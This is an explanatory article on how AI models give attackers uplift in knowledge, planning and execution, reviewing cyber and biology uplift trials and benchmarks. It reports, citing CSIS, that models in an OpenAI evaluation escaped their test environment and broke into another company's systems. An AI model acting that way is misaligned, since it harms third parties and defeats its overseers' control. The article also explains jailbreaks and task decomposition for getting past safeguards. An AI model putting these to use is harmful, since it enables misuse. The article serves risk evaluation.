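# Knowledge, planning and execution as three kinds of AI uplift to attackers

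## What attacker uplift is and how its three kinds are told apart

Attacker uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using AI, compared with what the same attacker could do without it. The term is used in the debate about misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It most often refers to help with intrusions into computer systems or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers run uplift studies before they release a model, and governments commission others. The findings influence who may use a model and under what restrictions.

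A model can help an attacker by explaining something (knowledge uplift), working out a sequence of steps (planning uplift) or carrying steps out (execution uplift). The difference matters for testing and protection because an attacker may be unable to act on a good explanation, and may never need one if software does the work.

### Uplift as a difference

In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction:

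uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the baseline)

P stands for probability, and the baseline is the set of tools and help the attacker would have had without the model, such as web search or textbooks. The same subtraction can also measure speed (hours saved) and scale (additional targets reached). Studies differ in which attacker and baseline they use and in what they count as success.

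The same AI model can give very different amounts of uplift depending on the attacker and the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Marlow Freight, a fictional haulage firm, hires a penetration tester to break into its network, with written permission and an agreed scope. The tester succeeds if she reaches a marked file on an internal server within five days. Suppose a junior tester succeeds 10% of the time with a search engine and 35% of the time with the model. Her uplift is 25 percentage points. A senior tester goes from 80% to 88% with the same model, an uplift of 8 points. A state intelligence service would succeed 99% of the time either way, so its uplift in probability is zero, though its team might finish sooner. If the junior tester already had last year's free chatbot, and succeeded 28% of the time with that, the new model would add only 7 points.

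*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. The 157 participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks, half of them with AI tools from 2025 and half without. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. The difference AI makes to the probability of success is close to zero when the attacker would fail or succeed either way. A null result on a task that nobody can complete therefore doesn't show that the model is useless on an easier one.

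AI does not necessarily help beginners most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, with attackers ranging from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions). They found no uniform pattern in how much AI helped attackers across this scale. Their figures rest on estimates from experts and from language models playing experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's existing money, skill, staff and materials to a partly built ladder. A model adds rungs, and the same rungs bring a well-equipped laboratory within reach of a goal that remains far above a lone novice.

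Even "novice" has no fixed meaning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. For most of their study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with some training. Their chemistry participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a chemistry degree. Someone who has passed a chemistry course can use answers that someone without that training would not understand, so the two definitions could give different uplift for the same model.

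The baseline varies just as much. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with public tools, which in their study meant a search engine. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes a weaker AI model as the baseline and defines misuse uplift on a set of malicious tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

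where r_attack is the share of the tasks an attacker completes with help from the strong model, and r_weak the share the weak model completes when asked directly. On easy tasks the weak model already succeeds, so the difference shrinks towards zero. A baseline without AI suits the question of how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. For a decision about releasing one more model, the fairer comparison is with everything attackers can already get, other models included, and that baseline rises every time somebody publishes a better free model.

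Clymer and colleagues extend the subtraction from a single attacker to everyone who might try. They estimate the existing risk from how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how much time novices are willing to spend. An AI assistant shortens the work, which raises the chance of success for a given number of weeks. Protections against misuse add time back because the attacker has to get around them. Uplift is the risk with the protected assistant on the market minus the risk without it. On this account, a model can do harm without making any expert better, by making a task short enough that more people are willing to complete it.

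Measured uplift also depends on which outcome is counted and how the groups are compared. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The gain in percentage points depends on the internet group's success rate. If 1% of that group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 4.5% with the model, a gain of 3.5 points; if 30% had succeeded, they would mean about 67%, a gain of 37 points. Writing a protocol is also a different outcome from completing the work. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* gives figures from a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, in which 5.2% of participants with AI completed a multi-stage virology procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That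 1.4-point gap is well within chance.

### Knowledge, planning and execution

Two questions separate the three kinds: what leaves the model, and what must the human still do?

| Kind | What leaves the model | What the human must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge uplift | Facts, explanations, answers about single steps | Choose the steps, order them, perform them, notice when they fail |
| Planning uplift | An ordered set of steps, fitted to the attacker's own constraints and revised as results come in | Perform the steps and report what happened |
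| Execution uplift | A change in the world, made through tools, code or equipment | Set the goal, give access, and do whatever the system cannot |

Marlow Freight's junior tester could work with any of three models. The first answers her questions, such as how a certain type of login system works or what an error message means, but she decides where to look next and types every command herself. The second writes the test plan. She gives it the agreed scope, the five days, the tools on her laptop and an honest account of her skills, and it returns an ordered list of steps. When she reports on the second day that one route is closed, it reorders the remaining steps. She still types every command. The third is an agent, meaning a model that chooses actions, carries them out with tools, observes the results and continues. It works inside a scaffold, the code and tools around a model that let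 it act over many steps. She sets the scope and watches. By evening the agent has logged in to a server and copied the marked file, both of which are events on Marlow's network regardless of what text the model produced along the way.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, 2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, a system for penetration testing. The newer version runs autonomously, while the older one is a close practical counterpart to the planning model. In the older version, one model session keeps the overall plan, another turns the current task into commands, and a third interprets the output. A human operator runs each command and returns the result, including any errors. In Lovelace's experiments, the operator could not select actions, correct the model or change the plan. The operator took part in every step but contributed no judgement, so the human's remaining task is a better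 guide to the kind of uplift than whether a human is present.

### How the kinds come apart

It is tempting to treat the three as a staircase, with execution presupposing planning and planning presupposing knowledge. Test results do not support this.

A model may explain every step of a task and still put the steps in the wrong order. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) tested five language models on ordering the steps of recipes, which had only six to eight steps each. The models often kept the rough sequence but struggled with the exact position of each step, and they did worse on longer recipes. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and cooking is a narrow domain. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) describes a similar weakness in biology, where leading models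 often generated incomplete or inconsistent protocols. The study by Gupta and colleagues suggests a similar limit when people plan with a model's help. Experts sometimes rated model-assisted attack plans as equal to expert instruction across CBRN domains, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain.

*PentestChain* (2026) reports that small and mid-sized models frequently describe an attack correctly but then fail to carry it out through their tools, and calls this the "knowledge-execution gap." Better-structured tool interfaces recover a large part of the lost performance, so the gap comes partly from the scaffold and partly from the model.

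Planning and execution also fail separately. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reviews 28 systems and sorts their failures into two types. The first comes from missing tools or poor prompts, and engineers can readily fix it. The second comes from weak planning and losing track of the state of the test, and it persists however good the tools are. The study attributes this second type to agents not estimating how hard a task is while they work on it, which leaves them unable to judge when to abandon a task.

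A system can also carry out a plan that came from elsewhere. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.5 model, outperformed all earlier systems but had trouble keeping long plans coherent. The researchers then connected language-model agents to a classical planner, an older kind of program that searches for a sequence of actions using formal rules about what each action requires and changes. Success rates rose by more than 20%. The plan can also come from a person. If Marlow's senior tester writes the whole plan and leaves an agent to run it overnight, the agent does a night's work for her without teaching her anything or helping her plan.

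In the reverse case, a model helps with planning but not execution. Any capable model does this when it has no tools. The kind of uplift therefore depends on the deployment as well as the model, and a developer can change it by adding tools to an existing product, without retraining the model.

The strongest systems may still combine all three. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models worked out the route and followed it with little human direction.

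### Two borderline cases: the protocol and the program

Under the definitions above, a model that repeats a published laboratory protocol provides knowledge uplift, even though the protocol is a complete list of steps in order. The model has not chosen or ordered any steps for this particular user, who could have found the same pages in a library. Planning uplift begins when the model alters the protocol to fit the user's equipment, time and skill. For attack planning, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a static manual with an AI model that can answer follow-up questions, adapt instructions to what the user has, and help when something goes wrong.

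Scientists make such alterations all the time. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) collects 149 test tasks from changes that working scientists made to published protocols, and checks whether an answer deals with the later steps that a change affects. Written protocols also contain mistakes. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests whether a system can repair both errors that the researchers planted, such as a missing step that a later one depends on, and errors that experts found in protocols by student competition teams. A protocol that is complete on paper may therefore still need planning before anyone can use it. It also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words.

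Gupta and colleagues make a related distinction within planning. They call uplift generative when the model helps to write a plan from scratch, and revisionist when it helps to improve an existing one. To measure generative uplift, they compared people who had the model from the start with people who did not. To measure revisionist uplift, they had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group worked a second day without the model, so some of the measured revisionist uplift may have come from the extra day of work.

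Working code is harder to classify because it leaves the model as text, like an explanation, but acts as soon as somebody runs it. Suppose a model writes Marlow's tester a script that lists every server running outdated software. Unlike an explanation, the script is useful to her even if she doesn't understand it, but nothing happens on the network until she runs it. The case is easier to classify if each stage of the attack pathway (the chain of stages from intention to harm) is considered separately. The model has done the work of making the tool, which is execution uplift, but the human still has to use it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* similarly describes agents that find weaknesses, write the code and carry out intrusions as "digital artifact generation combined with partial operational execution". A protocol differs from a script because it still needs someone able to carry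 out the steps it describes.

### A division without an official vocabulary

The three-way division is an analytical tool that no standards body has adopted. Real assistance mixes the kinds within a single conversation, and the word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how leading organisations use the term in conflicting ways. A RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK institute limits uplift studies to what bad actors could do. Anthropic uses the term for CBRN risks without a methodological definition, and OpenAI seldom uses it but has applied it to differences between versions of a model. *Principles and Guidelines* also objects that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or lower it, as the negative figure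 in the Active Site trial illustrates.

Some definitions of uplift would exclude one of the three kinds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI raises a beginner's real-world skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. An agent that does the whole task for a beginner doesn't improve the beginner's skill, so it would give no real uplift in this sense, no matter how much damage resulted.

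Other writers classify uplift by its effect. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). Others separate capability uplift from throughput uplift or, as RAND does, "onboarding" from execution. Any of the three kinds of help could produce any of these effects. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard list of attackers' techniques, had a category for all 13,873 observations of malicious activity that Anthropic mapped onto it, but it has no entry for an AI system that directs an attack without human intervention. Anthropic says using AI this way distinguishes the most dangerous actors.

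### Safeguards, jailbreaks and capability thresholds

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse. In the typical set that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate programs called classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account after a ban, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of weaknesses and fixes them quickly. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, capability sets the upper limit of uplift, and guardrails and disposition determine how much of it the model provides. A study of a model without safeguards therefore measures something different from a study of the product on sale. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, which slowed them down.

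A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks are technical. Others consist of ordinary persuasion over a long conversation, as Klempner (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, based on tests by the safety company that employs him. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewriting any question so that the model responds as it would with no restrictions. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker may have to find a new way past the safeguards for every question, while a universal jailbreak removes that work after the first success. Decomposition is a separate problem, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so that no single request need trigger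 a refusal.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for CBRN weapons, which describes "expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift" beyond public tools, enough for a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The evaluators object that the developer never defines how much uplift is material. The threshold also mentions only one kind of help, instruction, although producing and deploying a weapon requires much more. Murray and colleagues object more broadly that such thresholds trigger protections when a model reaches a certain ability, but nobody has measured the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce it.

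## Knowledge uplift and where explanation stops helping

An explanation helps an attacker only if they know what to ask, receive a correct answer, recognise that it is correct, and apply it.

Errors compound over a long task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten steps, a model answers a question about any one step correctly 70% of the time, and acting on one wrong answer ruins the attempt. A user who believes every answer gets all ten steps right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With the same model, a user who can spot a wrong answer and ask once more gets each step right 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), and all ten right about 39% of the time, provided the second answer is as likely to be right as the first.

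### Where an answer can fail

A beginner often doesn't know what a problem is called, or which details of it matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site laboratory trial of 153 novices, half of whom had language models as well as the internet. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although much of what goes wrong in a laboratory is easier to photograph than to describe. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio) reviewed that group's conversations and found that the mid-2025 models in the trial handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. Part of the difficulty of asking therefore comes from the model, and newer models have reduced it.

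Experts have less trouble here. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), even basic university training in biology may help people get more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The evidence for this is thin. Hong and colleagues could test it on only one task, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing over several days). They found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped, though almost everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

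The model's answer may be wrong. When participants in the trial had to choose and assemble pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. An expert may get the same wrong answer but is more likely to notice the error.

Novices find it hard to notice a model's errors even when they try. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Among participants who said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 45% and those without averaged about 35%. About 83% of the model users had tried to verify the models' answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, presumably because the models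 were usually more accurate than they were. A novice therefore risks rejecting correct answers by doubting the model and accepting wrong ones by trusting it, while an expert can choose which answers to doubt.

Explanation also helps more when mistakes show quickly, so it goes further in computer intrusion, where the attacker can test most answers immediately, than in laboratory work. If a model gives Marlow Freight's junior tester a wrong command, she sees it fail within seconds and can paste the error back and ask again. A cell culture may take days to die, and a researcher can't tell from the dead cells which step killed them.

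Experts are best able to meet the last condition, applying the answer, but they gain the least from an explanation because they often could have done what it describes anyway. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Novices face a different obstacle, which writers on biological weapons have argued about since long before chatbots existed.

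### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge, such as a list of ingredients or the temperature of an incubator, is easy to write down, unlike tacit knowledge. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the term "tacit knowledge" to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and describes how its author picked up such knowledge over nearly three decades of safety work.

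Nature's 2014 editorial *A little knowledge* describes a harmless case from physics. Scientists in Moscow reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that laboratories in the United States and United Kingdom could not reproduce. The disagreement lasted about two decades and bred mistrust, although the Western physicists were experts and knew what the Russians claimed to have measured. The editorial treats this as a case of expertise that people pass on through direct contact.

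Scholars of weapons programmes make a similar argument about biology. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite on this barrier, argues that states and terrorist groups have found biological weapons slow, expensive and disappointing, however much they invested. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a programme depends on specialists and on an organisation that keeps them working together. If she is right, a complete set of instructions removes only a small part of the difficulty. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies this point to language models, arguing that delicate procedures need muscle memory and a trained eye, which people get from a mentor at the bench and not from text.

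The opposing view starts by distinguishing two kinds of "tacit" knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) includes both skills that are hard to put into words, such as reading the subtle visual cues of a reaction, and received wisdom, such as the unwritten parts of a protocol. A model may be little help with the first kind. But a forum, a thesis or a supplier's help page may well explain what one paper leaves out, and a model trained on all of these can repeat the explanation. Revill and Jefferson (2023) had argued that information and communications technology in general was already eroding some aspects of tacit knowledge.

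Test results partly support this view. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Anthropic reported that its Claude models went from below the experts to comfortably above them on the same kind of test within a year. One would expect unwritten experience to matter most in troubleshooting. A sceptic could reply that a question about a failed experiment already includes the observations that require a trained eye. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) leaves open whether AI lowers the tacit barrier or only makes explicit knowledge easier to get.

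Laboratory results complicate both positions. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and what healthy cells look like, but more than half of the group without models managed it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols, everyone did surprisingly well and the model made no visible difference.

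If beginners can learn sterile technique from videos, tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than the weapons literature suggests, at least for routine procedures. That would not show that AI lowered the barrier. Videos are part of the baseline against which a model's uplift is measured, so a model can add less on the skills that videos already teach well.

### What knowledge benchmarks measure

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The troubleshooting questions above come from one such benchmark, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models with experts, each question had four to ten statements, and respondents had to identify every true one. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time, so scores look low even for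 specialists. Experts averaged 22%, novices with only the internet 5%, and novices with models 28%.

Someone competent has written the benchmark question, chosen the relevant details and used the right terms, and someone competent also marks the answer. A high score is therefore good evidence for one of the four conditions, that a correct answer is available, but it does not test whether the other three hold. Hong and colleagues similarly criticise developers and policymakers for reading benchmarks full of expert vocabulary as predictions of what a novice could do.

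Scores also fall when the questions are less structured. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology research questions, replaces multiple choice with open answers and requires models to find or open the material they need. Accuracy dropped by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. The biology and the models had changed little, so a good part of the earlier score must have come from the format.

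Other 2026 benchmarks try to get closer to daily work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because existing tests rely on charts and images selected for publication, while real laboratories produce failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test with a similar name, gave agents real laboratory records up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had relevant knowledge they had failed to use unprompted. This is a start-up's own preprint with 20 tasks and a single run of each, so the exact figure deserves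 little weight. The pattern still matters for misuse, because a novice can't supply the hint.

Question-and-answer benchmarks may also understate the danger from an agent that does the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that these tests establish expert-level knowledge but do not address whether a model can carry out multi-step work with tools.

### Novices with models on computer-based tasks

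Tests with human participants restore some of the missing conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had science training and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

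Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, an increase of between three and four times. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Experts using the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

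On the eighth set, a long virology problem, participants scored about the same with models (0.53) as without them (0.58). The researchers had given every participant the published paper that the problem was based on, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read the right literature rather than search for it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this set, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, much of the models' value on the other sets came from finding and selecting information, and a user who already had the key document gained little.

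Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25; on LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. In these cases, the novices made the results worse by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. Assisted novices scored higher than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found some of those questions online, which weakens the comparison.

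The participants most often named conceptual explanations as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. In their written responses, however, access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points and had no significant effect on how much participants explained or researched independently. These numbers are rough because a language model coded the responses. They suggest that a model helps a beginner partly by checking work that the beginner can't check, which bears on the third condition more than the second.

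All of these tasks can be completed on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares Zhang and colleagues' result with the laboratory trial and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

### Novices with models in the laboratory

Few studies have tested novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each had three days and two attempts to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a protein, which the researchers looked for with a mass spectrometer.

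Three of the five participants with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four with ChatGPT and three without had done so, and the spectrometer confirmed the protein for three with ChatGPT and two without. With groups this small, the first-attempt gap is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

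The result is also limited because experts helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group worked with only its assigned tools. The researchers also concluded that the task was too easy to show a difference between the groups, because people without AI mostly managed it. They argue that such studies should aim to describe how uplift happens rather than to reach statistical significance, and their observations are the more useful part of the study. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this error, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

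Hong and colleagues' trial is much larger and better controlled. It ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. Participants then received goals without instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

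Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The three core steps were culturing cells, assembling DNA, and producing virus particles. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
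| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, those who attended throughout | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Statistical estimate for the core sequence | – | – | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| Statistical estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The estimates in the last two rows come from a model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences between participants. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the study because so few people had finished the core sequence. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, although the typical-task estimate gives a probability of about 86% that there was some benefit. The cell-culture result for regular attenders is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons.

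For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the group with models. That group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. People who used the models more did not do measurably better, though, and their belief that the models had helped them declined between the second week and the eighth. Over the same weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

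Rodriguez and colleagues used the DNA task to test whether the headline result shows, as many readers thought, that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. In this task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection before doing anything by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 77 succeeded.

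The recount reduced the number of people who chose correctly and then failed in the lab from 44 to 17. The success rate among people who started with a workable plan could therefore be as high as 41%, though this may overstate how well an average novice would do, since people who chose carefully may also have worked carefully. Most of those who failed at this task after requesting materials had already made the wrong choice before they began the lab work. That choice needed no manual skill, and a better model could have got it right. The recount doesn't show that the models gave no uplift, because participants without models had to make the same choice.

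### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues' trial would almost certainly have detected it. The upper end of their interval for this ratio is 2.6. Their result contradicts claims that models of that generation turned beginners into competent virologists.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes in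 the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead of the internet group. RAND's cyber trial had the same problem on its harder tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable given the better advice, but advice is only one of the four conditions. No comparable trial of whether novices do better in the laboratory with 2026 models was known in October 2026, and none appears to have come out by early November, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The best experimental evidence on laboratory uplift is therefore more than a year older than the models people now use.

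The trial's success rates are a poor guide to real attacks because they could be too high or too low. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, avoid attention or join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects. But they also worked only in fixed sessions for eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and had general-purpose models without specialised biology tools, and a determined person wouldn't accept those limits. The volunteers were beginners, so the trial doesn't show how much a model adds for someone with a biology degree, who is better placed to use it.

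A trial of this size is too small to reliably detect changes in the rate of rare events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people around the world attempted something catastrophic, and that AI models raised their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of successes would rise from one to three. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, and a trial with 77 people would most likely produce no successes in either group.

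## Planning uplift and what a usable plan requires

Planning uplift is help with deciding what to do first, what to leave out and when to abandon an approach. Someone who can get a correct answer to every question about a task still has to make these decisions. Planning uplift is harder to measure than knowledge uplift because there is no answer key to grade a plan against. Two very different plans may both work, and a plan that reads well may fail at a step nobody thought to check.

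### From correct facts to a usable plan

Planning involves splitting the goal into steps, ordering them by what each depends on, fitting them to the available money, time and skill, preparing for likely failures, and revising the plan when something goes wrong.

At Marlow Freight, the junior tester asks a model for everything relevant to her five-day test and gets four statements, all of them true:

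- A survey of the network takes a day and a half.
- The only way to the server with the marked file is through the dispatch system.
- Her contract requires two days' notice before she touches the dispatch system, because drivers depend on it.
- Getting from the dispatch system to the server takes two days.

If she works down the list, she surveys the network, gives notice, waits, and then starts on the dispatch system. That takes 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 5.5 days, so she misses the deadline by half a day. If she gives notice on the first morning and runs the survey while she waits, the survey adds no time, and she finishes in 2 + 2 = 4 days. Both plans use the same four facts, which don't include an instruction to send the notice first.

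The better order may still not suit her. The two days allowed for the last stage might be enough only for a senior tester, and if she needs three, she finishes at the end of the fifth day with no time for mistakes. A plan fitted to her skill would have a simpler last stage or include a colleague's help with it. A careful planner would also prepare for Marlow withdrawing permission to test the dispatch system during a busy week, by looking for a second route that she could give notice for on Monday. That notice takes one extra email on Monday, but if she thinks of it only on Wednesday, she has to wait two more days.

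### Plans written once and plans revised along the way

A plan written in advance can include alternatives but can't cover everything. If each of eight steps could turn out in three ways, and each outcome called for a different next step, a complete plan would need up to 3⁸, or 6,561, branches. Someone who reports back after every step needs advice on only the eight outcomes that occur.

Revising a plan therefore requires continued access to the model, or to a person who can do the same job. An attacker still has a saved plan after the developer closes their account, but it becomes less useful each time something happens that it doesn't cover. To get a revision from the model, the attacker also has to describe what happened, and those messages give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

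Human mentors can revise plans too, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that every conversation with one may expose the plot to informants or surveillance. A model gives similar flexible guidance to somebody working alone. A commercial chatbot still carries some risk of exposure because the company running it may keep records. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, removes that risk if the attacker runs it privately. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that this leaves no account, no logs and no provider able to withdraw access.

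Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which suggests that a fixed plan is of limited use on its own. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this to the difficulty of carrying out the instructions. Readers may also have got stuck and had nobody to ask, and the historical record can't show how much each problem contributed. The distinction matters because a model could help with the second problem even if it has no tools.

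### How well models plan on harmless tasks

The recipe-ordering test showed that language models of GPT-4o's generation planned poorly even on short tasks. Current tests are much longer and require the model to find the steps as well as order them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, set AI agents 327 tasks in a simulated retail business with 1,665 software tools. An agent can't see the whole collection. It searches for tools, gets at most 30 per search, and then decides which one to use. Each tool turns some kinds of information into others. For example, one might take a product name and a store name and return the stock level. If D is the set of information types the agent already has, a tool is usable only when all its inputs are in D. After a successful call,

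D_new = D ∪ D_out

where D_out is the set of types the tool returns. The agent has to get from its starting information to the information the customer wants, and the shortest route takes between five and nine tool calls. It has 100 turns to do so. Because each tool has defined inputs and outputs, a program can work out the valid routes in advance, and nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

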